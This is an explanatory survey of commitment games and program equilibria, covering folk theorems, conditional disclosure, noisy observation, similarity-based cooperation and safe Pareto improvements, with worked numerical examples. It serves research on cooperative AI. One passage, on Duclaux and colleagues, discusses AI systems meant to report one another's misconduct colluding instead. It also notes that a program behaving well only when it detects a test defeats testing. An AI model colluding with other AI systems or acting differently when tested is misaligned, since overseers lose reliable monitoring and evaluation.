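In the fishing game, cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other side's by 3. If Alice cooperates with probability a and Bob with probability b, Alice averages 3b − a and Bob averages 3a − b. The diagram plots every pair of average payoffs they can reach. Number signs mark the pairs that the theorem allows, and dots mark feasible pairs that give Alice or Bob less than 0.

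```
Bob's payoff

3  .
 8/3  ........#  (0, 8/3)
       .......##########
  2     ......###################  (2, 2)
         .....####################
          ....#####################
  1        ...######################
            ..#######################
             .########################
  0           #########################  (8/3, 0)
                       .................
                                .........
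 -1                                      .

    -1        0        1        2        3   Alice's payoff
```

Here are a few of the agreements in the marked area.

| Alice cooperates | Bob cooperates | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | One time in three | 0 | 8/3 |
| Always | Half the time | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Always | Always | 2 | 2 |
| One time in three | Always | 8/3 | 0 |
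| Half the time | Half the time | 1 | 1 |
| Never | Never | 0 | 0 |

The agreement in the top row gives Alice no more than she would get from mutual defection. Bob can't get her to accept less, because if he cooperated less than one time in three, she would average less than 0 and would do better with a program that always defects.

The upper right edge of the marked area runs from (0, 8/3) through (2, 2) to (8/3, 0). Every agreement on this edge is *Pareto efficient*, meaning no other agreement makes one side better off without making the other worse off. But the theorem also covers wasteful agreements inside the area, such as one where both sides overfish half the time. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium.

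### Agreements that need a shared coin

In the fishing game, Alice and Bob can reach every feasible payoff by randomizing separately. In other games, they need to coordinate their random choices. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the following example.

| | Bob fights | Bob relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Alice relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

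Each player can secure 2 by fighting. If they toss a coin to decide who relinquishes, each gets 5 on average. If their programs randomize separately, they will sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. The most they can then each get on average is 3.125, when each fights with probability 5/8.

Kalai and colleagues solve this by building a lottery into the commitment devices. Each device names an agreement, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices name the same agreement, the lottery's result is the part of the two numbers' sum after the decimal point. If Alice's number is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3. The agreement could have Alice fight and Bob relinquish if the result is below 0.5, and the reverse otherwise. As long as Bob picks his number at random, every result is equally likely whatever Alice picks, so she can't rig the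 lottery. If the devices name different agreements, each takes its fallback action, which serves as the punishment.

The lottery fails if one side can see the other's number before choosing its own. For a simple coin toss, the researchers suggest that each side publish a large product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can feasibly work out how many prime factors it has, but the side that built it can prove the count later by revealing the factors. Alice wins if both products have the same number of prime factors, and otherwise Bob wins.

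Kalai and colleagues used such devices to prove the folk theorem for every two-player game with finitely many actions, and their result includes payoffs that need a shared lottery. Their devices are also *voluntary*. Either player can decline to commit and choose an action in the original game, and the other player's device can't react to that choice. It can still react to the refusal, so declining doesn't protect a player from punishment.

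Conditional commitments can also contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. They therefore require each commitment device to respond to the other device itself, such as the text of the other shop's advertisement, and to specify a definite action for every device it might be paired with. They describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life.

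### A stable agreement still has to be chosen

The folk theorem shows that a good agreement can be stable, but not that Alice and Bob will choose one, or that the one they choose will be fair. Suppose Alice submits the AgreementBot for (2, 2) and Bob submits the one for (0, 8/3). The texts differ, so each program punishes the other, and both principals get 0. This is what they would have got without any commitment, even though both wanted to cooperate and were able to commit.

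Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with an endless supply of contracts. The sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one, and they are unlikely to do so without talking first. Cheap talk is more useful here than in the original dilemma. If Alice announces that she will submit the program for (2, 2) and Bob believes her, he does best to submit it too, and she has no reason to mislead him. But talk doesn't settle which agreement they should pick. Alice would prefer something close to (8/3, 0), and Bob something close to (0, 8/3).

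A shorter menu of devices can make this easier. Kalai and colleagues describe a divorcing couple who face a Prisoner's Dilemma and can each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs used here, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than hiring a tough one or none. If the other spouse hires a flexible lawyer, doing the same brings 2, and any other choice brings 0 or less. The couple don't have to negotiate over how to cooperate, because the menu offers only one way to do it.

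The researchers suggest designing menus that allow only efficient outcomes, or only fair ones. Someone would have to decide what counts as fair, and whoever writes the menu would have considerable power over the result. A menu that suits the parties may also be bad for everyone else. For example, when competing shops all promise to match any lower price, each may do best by charging the monopoly price, at their customers' expense. Some other approaches look for gains that don't require the parties to choose among rival agreements.

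### When one side has a secret

So far, the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know what every outcome is worth to each of them. Often they don't, though some hidden information causes little trouble. Kalai and colleagues describe a treasure that is buried in one of three places and takes two people to dig up. Each player lives at one of the places and knows only whether the treasure is there. If they can't communicate, they meet at the right place at most two-thirds of the time.

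Commitment devices can solve this. A player who has the treasure at home submits a device that stays there. Otherwise, the player submits a device that goes wherever the other device is staying. If neither device stays at home, both go to the third place. The players now always find the treasure, because each device's behaviour reveals what its owner knows and neither player has any reason to mislead the other.

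Bargainers often do have a reason. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) build on earlier work in political science to analyse two countries on the verge of war. Suppose Alice and Bob lead the countries and dispute a territory worth 1. War lowers each leader's payoff by 0.1. Bob wins with probability 0.3 if his army is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. He knows which it is, but Alice knows only that it is weak with probability 0.75. She offers him a share of the territory, and they fight if he refuses.

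| | Bob's army is weak | Bob's army is strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's payoff from war** | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Bob's payoff from war** | 0.2 | 0.6 |

An offer of 0.6 is just enough to satisfy Bob even if he is strong, and it leaves Alice with 0.4. An offer of 0.2 is enough only if he is weak. If Alice offers 0.2, she keeps 0.8 three times in four and otherwise fights a war worth 0.2 to her, for an average of 0.65. This is more than 0.4, so she makes the low offer, and they go to war one time in four.

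Binding promises alone can't remove this risk. Suppose an agreement always kept the peace and gave Bob a share that depended on what he said about his army. He would say whatever brought the larger share, so he would get the same share whether he was weak or strong. A strong Bob would accept no less than 0.6, leaving Alice at most 0.4. But she averages 0.5 by always fighting, so she would reject any agreement that guaranteed peace.

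The general condition behind this problem is *incentive compatibility*: nobody gains by pretending to have different private information. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) proves that conditional commitments can support exactly those feasible payoffs that are incentive compatible and *interim individually rational*. "Interim" means each party judges the agreement knowing its own secret but not the others'. The same obstacle can block a sale when the buyer and seller each hide what a house is worth to them. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in a broad class of such cases, no voluntary arrangement can ensure that every worthwhile sale goes through without an outside subsidy.

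### Disclosing a secret on condition

If Bob is strong, he might prove it by letting Alice's inspectors examine his army. Alice would then offer him 0.6. If everyone knew that he could do this safely, she would take a refusal as a sign of weakness, so she would learn how strong he was either way. Economists call this *unravelling*.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, however, the inspectors would also discover a weak point in Bob's defences. It is in one of two places, and Alice doesn't know which. Suppose a surprise attack on the right place would raise her payoff by 0.1 and lower Bob's by 0.2, while an attack on the wrong place would lower hers by 0.15. Guessing would lower her payoff by 0.025 on average, so she doesn't attack. After an inspection, she would offer Bob 0.6 and then attack the weak point, leaving him with 0.4. He would get 0.6 from fighting a war without disclosing anything,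 so he refuses the inspection and the war goes ahead.

Bob needs to disclose his strength only to someone who can't use that information against him. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) give each party a device that controls both how the party acts and what private information it discloses.

1. Each party learns its own secret and submits a device.
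2. Each device checks the others. If they are all the agreed devices, they disclose their secrets to one another and take the actions that the agreement specifies for those facts.
3. If one party submits a different device, the others tell it nothing and punish it.

Bob's device would admit the inspectors only if Alice's device commits to offering him 0.7 if he is strong and 0.2 if he is weak, and to not attacking his weak point. Alice learns where the weak point is only after she has given up the ability to attack it. A weak Bob can't claim the larger share, because the inspectors would see that his army is weak. The agreement no longer needs to be incentive compatible, because it depends on facts that Bob has proved.

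The table compares this agreement with the low offer and with a different peace agreement in which Bob's share equals his chance of winning a war.

| | Weak Bob's payoff | Strong Bob's payoff | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low offer, no disclosure | 0.2 | 0.6, after a war | 0.65 |
| Disclosure, shares of 0.2 or 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.675 |
| Disclosure, shares of 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

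With shares of 0.2 or 0.7, nobody loses compared with the low offer. If Bob is strong, he and Alice each gain 0.1 by avoiding war. The agreement in the bottom row, which uses the split from DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, also avoids war, but with these numbers Alice would be worse off than if nobody could commit. It can still be an equilibrium, because Bob can use his device to threaten war if she submits anything else, and war gives her only 0.5. An agreement can therefore be individually rational without improving on what would have happened without commitment.

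DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices of this kind can support every feasible, interim individually rational payoff, whether or not it is incentive compatible. With three or more parties, those who keep to the agreement still share their private information with one another to coordinate the punishment. They hide it from the deviator, who might otherwise use it to soften the punishment.

#### What the result assumes

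The parties must agree on the odds before anyone learns a secret, as Alice and Bob agree that there is a three in four chance that his army is weak. Disclosures must be impossible to fake. The devices must be able to read and recognize one another, and they need a trustworthy source of shared random numbers for agreements that involve a lottery. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that neither human institutions nor AI systems at the time had the transparency and commitment abilities this requires. They treated the result as an ideal to work towards.

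Conditional disclosure also isn't always necessary. If Bob could prove his strength without exposing the weak point, ordinary disclosure would be enough to prevent the war. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that advanced AI systems may be unable to prove one fact without exposing others. A neural network may not have cleanly separated parts, so showing another party the weights that prove its strength could also reveal a weakness they can exploit.

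The commitment itself raises a similar difficulty, because Alice has to examine Bob's device before she can trust it, and if his secret is stored in the code, she will learn it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* raises a related objection, that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private data in a separate module, so that Bob can show the code that governs his strategy without showing the data. Alternatively, copies of the two AI systems could inspect each other inside a sealed computing environment and report only what their devices decided. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete its contents.

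*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to an inventor who needs an investor. Suppose an invention is worth 1 with the investor's money and 0.4 without it. The investor won't pay without seeing the invention, but once he has seen it, he can use it without paying. The inventor therefore doesn't show it to him and gets 0.4. The paper proposes that the two sides' AI agents examine the invention and bargain over the price inside secure hardware. If the agents agree, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise it deletes everything. An equal split of the 0.6 gain would give the inventor 0.7 and the investor 0.3.

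This calculation assumes that the hardware is secure and that the agents can judge what the invention is worth. The researchers also consider agents that make mistakes, and find that limiting what the buyer's agent can spend and setting a minimum price for the seller's agent would preserve most of the gains. Several of the researchers worked for cryptocurrency firms or an investor in them, so they may have had a commercial interest in the technology.

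Deletion could also protect information about what each side is willing to pay. *Conditional Recall* (2025) proposes that AI agents share their valuations inside secure hardware and then forget them, so that neither side can use the information in later bargaining. But an agent could keep a hidden copy, so its promise to forget is credible only if the technology prevents this.

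## How much must each side know about the other's representative?

The devices described so far recognise one another exactly, but real representatives will rarely be so open. Economists first studied partial openness with human agents, whose instructions are contracts.

Suppose Alice and Bob each hire a skipper. Alice promises hers a bonus for matching the catch of Bob's boat, whether modest or large. Bob offers his skipper the same terms, and both pin their contracts to the harbour wall. The skippers can both earn their bonuses by keeping to a modest catch, which gives Alice and Bob 2 each, ignoring wages. If Bob had paid his skipper to take a large catch regardless, Alice's skipper would have read this on the wall and taken a large catch too, leaving Bob with 0.

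These contracts have a flaw, because the skippers would also earn their bonuses if both overfished. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, prove that principals can do better when the contracts are common knowledge (everyone knows them, knows that everyone else does, and so on). Any Pareto-efficient outcome of the original game can then become the only *subgame-perfect* equilibrium of the game played through agents. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if nobody relies on a threat they wouldn't carry out. As with the folk theorem for programs, some of these outcomes favour Alice and others favour Bob.

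If the contracts are secret, Alice can pay her skipper to overfish. Bob's skipper can't see this and fishes as he would have anyway, so the original dilemma returns. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) concludes that secret contracts can't commit anyone if two conditions hold. The first is that everyone knows some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting him to work hard. The second is that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

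Katz adds that these conditions typically fail. Terms that a principal includes only to motivate an agent or to share risk with him may then commit the agent as a side effect. For example, Bob's skipper might insist on a fixed wage because he fears a bad season. If everyone in the harbour knows that skippers on fixed wages don't work the nets all night, Alice can expect a modest catch without reading the contract.

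A public contract is no better than a secret one if Alice can secretly change it. She could pin up the matching contract and then privately pay her skipper to ignore it. Changes do less damage if the other side sees the final version. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* studies two competing firms whose owners can renegotiate their managers' contracts until the contracts become common knowledge. In this setting, the contracts still have strategic value, and the owners can use them to reach many more outcomes, including the one with the highest joint profit.

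### A small chance of misreading

A contract or action can also fall between public and secret, when the other side sees it almost perfectly. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) studies a leader who acts first and a follower who observes the leader's choice with a small chance of error. In a variant of the fishing game that shows the problem, Alice's payoffs are the same as before, but Bob now does best by matching her.

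| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 2 | -1, 1 |
| **Alice defects** | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

If they choose at the same time, Alice defects, so Bob does too, and both get 0. If Alice goes first and Bob sees what she did, she cooperates, he matches her, and both get 2.

Suppose instead that Bob relies on a report that is wrong one time in a hundred. Then Alice cannot be certain to cooperate in equilibrium. If she were, Bob would dismiss any report that she had defected as an error and cooperate anyway, so she could defect and get 3. The only equilibrium without randomizing is therefore the one in which both defect. The argument also holds if the report is wrong one time in a million, and Bagwell concludes that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

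Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this depends on ruling out *mixed strategies*, in which players choose their actions at random with fixed probabilities. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome without noise, provided that the noise is small. In the variant above, it looks like this:

1. Alice cooperates 99 times in 100.
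2. Bob always cooperates after a good report. After a bad one, he cooperates about 66% of the time.
3. A bad report is equally likely to mean that Alice defected or that the report is wrong, since each has a probability of 0.99 × 0.01. Bob therefore does equally well whether he cooperates or defects.
4. Bob's response to bad reports costs Alice just enough that she also does equally well either way.

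Alice averages 1.99 and Bob 1.97, so they lose very little to the noise. Alice's occasional defections sustain the equilibrium because they give Bob a reason to take bad reports seriously.

But players may not reach such a delicate balance. *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* (Schlag and Oechssler, 2000) applies many models of learning and evolution to Bagwell's example. Almost all of them can end in the equilibrium where the leader has no advantage, and often only there. People seem to do better than the models. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000) reports an experiment with four versions of a similar game, each with a different signal quality, and finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

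Even a small cost of looking can have the same effect as noise. If Bob is sure of what he would find, he won't pay even a penny to check, so Alice can cheat. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader reduces payoffs to what they would be if the leader could not be observed. Commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. It also survives in the model in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024), where the follower can pay for a more precise signal, though again only in a mixed equilibrium.

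In Bagwell's game, Bob chooses his move after reading the report. He could instead bind a representative to copy the reported move. If Alice knows he has done so, she averages 1.97 by cooperating and 0.03 by defecting, so she cooperates, and Bob averages 1.99 without anyone randomizing. Noise in the report then does little harm, but Alice has to be sure that Bob's representative is bound.

### Seeing only how similar the other side is

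*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where both principals bind their representatives and neither representative can read the other. Each representative sees only a single, possibly noisy number that measures how different the two are. A trusted mediator might supply the number, or the representatives might know that they come from the same code base.

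In the simplest case, each principal chooses a threshold for its representative. The true difference between the representatives is the gap between their thresholds. Each representative sees this gap plus its own random error, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and cooperates if the total is no larger than its threshold.

Suppose both thresholds are 1. The gap is 0 and the error is never more than 1, so both representatives always cooperate. If Alice lowers her threshold to 1 − x, for some x up to 1/2, two things happen:

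- Her representative sees a difference of x plus the error and cooperates if this is at most 1 − x, which has probability 1 − 2x.
- Bob's representative also sees x plus an error, but still cooperates up to 1, which has probability 1 − x.

In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, each side's cooperation costs it 1 and gives the other side 3. Alice's average payoff is therefore

3(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 2 − x.

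She loses by lowering her threshold at all. Lowering it further is worse still, and so is raising it, which makes her representative look different without letting it defect. So it is an equilibrium for both sides to set a threshold of 1, despite the noise. The same reasoning works whenever cooperation gives the other side at least twice what the cooperating side gives up.

Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, so Alice and Bob could get stuck with thresholds of 0.5 and cooperate only half the time. If both thresholds are 0 or less, both representatives always defect, and this is an equilibrium too. The type of noise also matters. If the errors follow a bell curve and cooperating gives the other side exactly twice what the cooperator gives up, neither side cooperates more than half the time in any equilibrium of this kind.

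#### Which agreements a similarity score can support

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that representatives who see only a single number can sustain every individually rational agreement that they could sustain with full access to each other's code. The proof works like the one for AgreementBot, except that each policy sees only a score, which is 0 if both principals submitted the agreed policies and 1 otherwise. The representatives need to know very little, but whoever computes the score must know exactly which policy each principal agreed to submit.

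More natural scores support fewer agreements, which can help settle Alice and Bob's dispute from the last section over whether to choose the agreement worth 2 to each or one that favours one side. Oesterheld and colleagues consider scores that treat the players alike, show the smallest differences between exact copies, and let a principal look as different as possible without restricting what its policy does. They show that with such scores, in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, both principals get the same payoff in any equilibrium they could not jointly improve on by moving to another. If Alice were getting less than Bob, she could do better by submitting a copy of his policy.

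#### Learning to cooperate with similar systems

An equilibrium is little use if representatives can't find it, so Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks could. They used a harder version of the game, where cooperating meant reproducing one complicated mathematical function and defecting meant reproducing another. Mutual cooperation was worth -1 to each side and mutual defection -5. The two networks took turns learning the best response to each other.

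In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended up defecting and averaged -5.26. A network gains from cooperating only if its opponent already rewards similarity, and at the start neither does. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. In 26 of these runs, the networks still partially cooperated after learning to respond to each other, and the average over all 28 was -2.77. The two networks' payoffs typically differed by only about 0.04.

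The networks cooperated almost fully before they began learning from each other, and less afterwards. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that training against random opponents may not teach a network to recognise a skilled opponent that will defect.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses similarity in a different way, closer to Hofstadter's superrationality. An agent considering a change of strategy expects each similar agent to make the same change with probability b, because it treats its own choice as evidence about theirs. If b is 0, this gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium. In the fishing game, Alice saves 1 by switching to overfishing but expects to lose 3b because Bob may switch too. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium in which both act alike when b is above 1/3. In some of the paper's own games, the threshold is 1/2 or 2/3. This argument needs no binding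 commitment, but it works only on agents that accept the reasoning.

### Knowing roughly which program the other side has

Alice's representative can't tell from a similarity score what kind of program it is facing. In a model by Duclaux and colleagues, each program instead receives a list of probabilities for which program the other principal submitted. The list can range from identifying that program with certainty to being the same whatever the other principal submits. The researchers are mainly worried about AI systems that are supposed to report one another's misconduct, where mutual cooperation would be collusion, but the same mathematics applies to Alice and Bob.

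They first prove that partial knowledge can be useless. Suppose Alice can always swap in a program that takes whatever action she likes, without changing the list Bob's program receives, and Bob can do the same to her. Then, if neither side randomizes, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, so both defect. The problem is the same as with the secret contract, because even if Bob knows a great deal about Alice's program, it doesn't help him unless some of what he knows would change when she decided to cheat.

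Testing has the same weakness. If Bob's side tests Alice's program on sample situations, Alice can submit a program that behaves well in those and badly everywhere else. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests deter cheating only if the program can't tell the real interaction from a test.

#### Eight programs that know each other fully

To find out how much knowledge is enough, the researchers ran experiments with eight programs, using the payoffs from the original fishing game.

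| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Copies what the opponent does against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if it cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent |
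| DupocBot | Defects unless it can prove that the opponent cooperates |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent defects |

They began with full transparency. Principals can randomize among the eight programs, so there are infinitely many equilibria. All of them are blends of 21 "extreme" ones, just as every point in a triangle is a blend of its corners. These 21 fall into three groups.

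| Chance that both cooperate | Extreme equilibria | What each principal submits | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 2 |
| 11/18 | 1 | CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third, EBot a sixth | 1.5 |
| 0 | 4 | DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot | 0 |

DupocBot is the only program that both principals use in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each submits it at least one time in nine. Its presence keeps the other programs from being exploited. Suppose Bob submits CooperateBot two times in three and DupocBot otherwise. If Alice submits DefectBot, she gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot, for an average of 2, the same as she would get by cooperating. If Bob submitted DupocBot any less often, she would gain by defecting.

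The researchers then asked which equilibrium a population would reach if successful programs spread. In their simulations, programs met at random, and a program's share grew when it earned more than average. They started 1,000 populations with random shares of the eight programs, and all 1,000 ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every population, and CooperateBot and TitForTatBot both survived with it in 955 of them. DefectBot did well at first by exploiting unconditional cooperators, but it earned nothing against DupocBot.

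#### Blurring the view

Next, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program less certain information about the other. Each program received a list that put the most probability on the submitted program and those closest to it. The researchers measured distance in two ways. *Behavioural* distance is the number of opponents against which two programs act differently. By this measure, DupocBot and DefectBot are easy to confuse because they differ against only three of the eight opponents. *Syntactic* distance is based on how many edits it takes to turn one program's code into the other's.

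They defined the level of transparency, t, as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the list removes on average:

t = 1 − (uncertainty that remains) / (uncertainty at the start).

Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, or the answers to three yes-or-no questions. A transparency of 0.5 therefore means the list supplies 1.5 bits on average.

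Each program also has a level of *caution*. It adds up the probabilities of the opponents on its list that it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least as high as its caution. For example, suppose DupocBot's list gives a 70% chance of facing another DupocBot and a 30% chance of facing DefectBot. It cooperates if its caution is 70% or lower. DupocBot therefore loses its guarantee against exploitation, because it may cooperate with an opponent that turns out to be DefectBot.

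The researchers varied transparency in steps of 0.01 and looked for the lowest level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Transparency needed (behavioural) | Transparency needed (syntactic) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Full cooperation becomes possible abruptly as transparency rises. With behavioural distance and a caution of 0.8, both sides defect in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. At every level of caution in the table, all the populations cooperate fully at or above the threshold, and none do below it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even above the threshold.

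Below the threshold, populations almost always ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were three narrow ranges of transparency, all with behavioural distance: 0.03 with a caution of 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 with a caution of 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 with a caution of 0.9. In these ranges, populations cycled among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot without settling, and both sides cooperated in about 20% of encounters. Slightly more transparency brought back mutual defection, so cooperation doesn't rise steadily with transparency.

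Representatives that tolerate some doubt can thus cooperate on limited information, while those that require certainty need to know exactly which program they face. The two columns also show that the kind of information matters, not only the amount. At a caution of 0.5, knowing about an opponent's code helps cooperation more than knowing the same amount about its behaviour, while at 0.8 knowing about its behaviour helps more.

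#### How far the numbers can be trusted

These thresholds come from one game and a small, fixed set of programs. An equilibrium here means only that none of the eight programs would do better, and a program outside the set might. For example, against a mixture of two-thirds CooperateBot and one-third DupocBot, cooperators get 2. A program that defected against CooperateBot, but that DupocBot could prove would cooperate with it, would average 2.67. Two DupocBots would still be an equilibrium, since no program can get more than 2 against DupocBot.

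Duclaux and colleagues tried other sets of programs under full transparency. When they added two "troll" programs, one of which cooperates with every program except DupocBot, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. Because this troll cooperates with DefectBot but defects against DupocBot, DupocBot has difficulty spreading once it has become rare. Adding two more proof-based programs brought the figure back to 100%.

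Some of the results also depend on the unsolved problem about proof lengths mentioned earlier, which leaves open what DupocBot does against DBot and EBot. The main results assume that the proofs DupocBot would need are too long for it to find. If it can find them, 95.9% of populations still reached full cooperation under full transparency, and the rest were still defecting when the simulations ended. Full cooperation remains possible at high levels of partial transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. For more cautious programs, cooperative equilibria appear at some low levels of transparency, vanish as transparency rises, and then return.

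## Can representatives help when the principals disagree about what would happen without a deal?

Alice and Bob can agree to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because they agree about the *default outcome*, meaning what would happen if they made no joint commitment. Both would defect and get 0, so cooperating for 2 each is a gain. They may not agree about the default outcome in Chicken, where winning is worth 5, losing 1, both swerving 3 and crashing -9.

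Suppose Alice thinks she would win four times in five and lose the rest. She expects 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 from playing, so she will reject any agreement worth less to her. If Bob is equally confident, he will do the same. An agreement acceptable to both would have to be worth at least 8.4 in total, but no outcome of Chicken is worth more than 6. A coin toss over who swerves, for example, gives each an average of 3. Alice and Bob can't both be right about their chances, and if each dares because they expect the other to swerve, they crash. But no fixed agreement that would prevent the crash looks better to both of them than playing.

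Comparing expectations might not help, because each driver has reason to claim they expect to win, whatever they really believe (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*). Principals may also have no firm expectation. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) notes that people often delegate a decision because they can't evaluate it well themselves. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) calls the choice among several equilibria "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem".

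### Improving every outcome at once

Oesterheld and Conitzer get around the disagreement by replacing the original game, G, with a similar game, G′, in which every outcome is at least as good, rather than with a single agreed outcome. Π(G) denotes the outcome that the representatives would reach in G, and nobody needs to know what it is. G′ is a *safe Pareto improvement* on G if every principal is certain to get at least as much from Π(G′) as from Π(G). The improvement is strict if at least one principal might also get more.

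To compare Π(G) with Π(G′) without knowing either, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the representatives:

1. They never take a dominated action, and deleting such actions from the game doesn't change how they play.
2. They play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure, or are *isomorphic*, if renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other. Rescaling means replacing every payoff v with mv + b, where m is positive.

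In their example, two countries both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Say that Alice and Bob lead the countries and each appoints a representative to handle the dispute. Each representative chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert or yield it.

| | Bob: army, demand | Bob: army, yield | Bob: no army, demand | Bob: no army, yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: army, demand** | -3, -3 | 2, 0 | 5, -5 | 5, -5 |
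| **Alice: army, yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, -5 | 5, -5 |
| **Alice: no army, demand** | -5, 5 | -5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Alice: no army, yield** | -5, 5 | -5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country without an army gets invaded if the other has one, so going unarmed is dominated. By default, the representatives will use only the top left quarter of the table, where the choice between demanding and yielding has the same pattern as Chicken. If both demand, they go to war and each side gets -3.

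To improve on this, Alice and Bob each tell their representative to raise no army and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as worth -3, although it is really worth 1 to each side. The representatives now face the same four pairs of numbers as in the top left quarter, so by assumption they make the same demands as before. A country that would have won the desert still wins it. If there would have been a war, there is now a harmless clash, and each side gets 1 instead of -3. Alice and Bob can see that this is an improvement without estimating how likely war was.

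The false value is essential. If the representatives knew that a clash was worth 1, each would do better by demanding than by yielding, whatever the other side did. Both would always demand, so each country would get 1. A leader who expected to win 2 by default would never agree to that.

The instructions must also depend on the other side giving the same ones, or Alice could send an army against an unarmed Bob and get 5. A variant of AgreementBot can do this by playing the altered game against a matching program, and otherwise raising an army and demanding the desert. A leader who submits a different program then gets at most 0, and one who keeps to the agreement never gets less than 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a program equilibrium can support any safe Pareto improvement in this way, as long as each side's default payoff is individually rational.

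Someone might object that two equally placed countries should expect the game's only symmetric equilibrium, in which each demands the desert one time in four. That equilibrium is worth 0.75 to each, so they could agree to yield and get 1 each instead. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that they made the example symmetric only for simplicity, and that in many games it isn't clear which equilibrium to expect.

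Sometimes one principal can make the improvement alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource and must each choose between two projects. Alice's robot has an incentive to steal the resource, so Bob's robot wastes effort guarding it. If Alice binds her robot not to steal, Bob's can stop guarding. She also tells her robot to value each combination of projects as if the theft and guarding were still happening, so the robots compete over projects as before.

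### Drawing threats towards something harmless

An older proposal makes threats less harmful by changing a representative's goals. In 2017, Baumann suggested giving an AI agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that its principal doesn't share. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of a business owner, Bob, whose rival Alice wants him to leave a local market. She threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Suppose Bob makes his representative care as much about preventing her from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is equally likely to work. If the representative refuses to give in and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

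A policy of never giving in to threats would hurt Alice. A surrogate goal leaves her chances unchanged, so she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her a reason by making his representative slightly less likely to give in to the advertisements.

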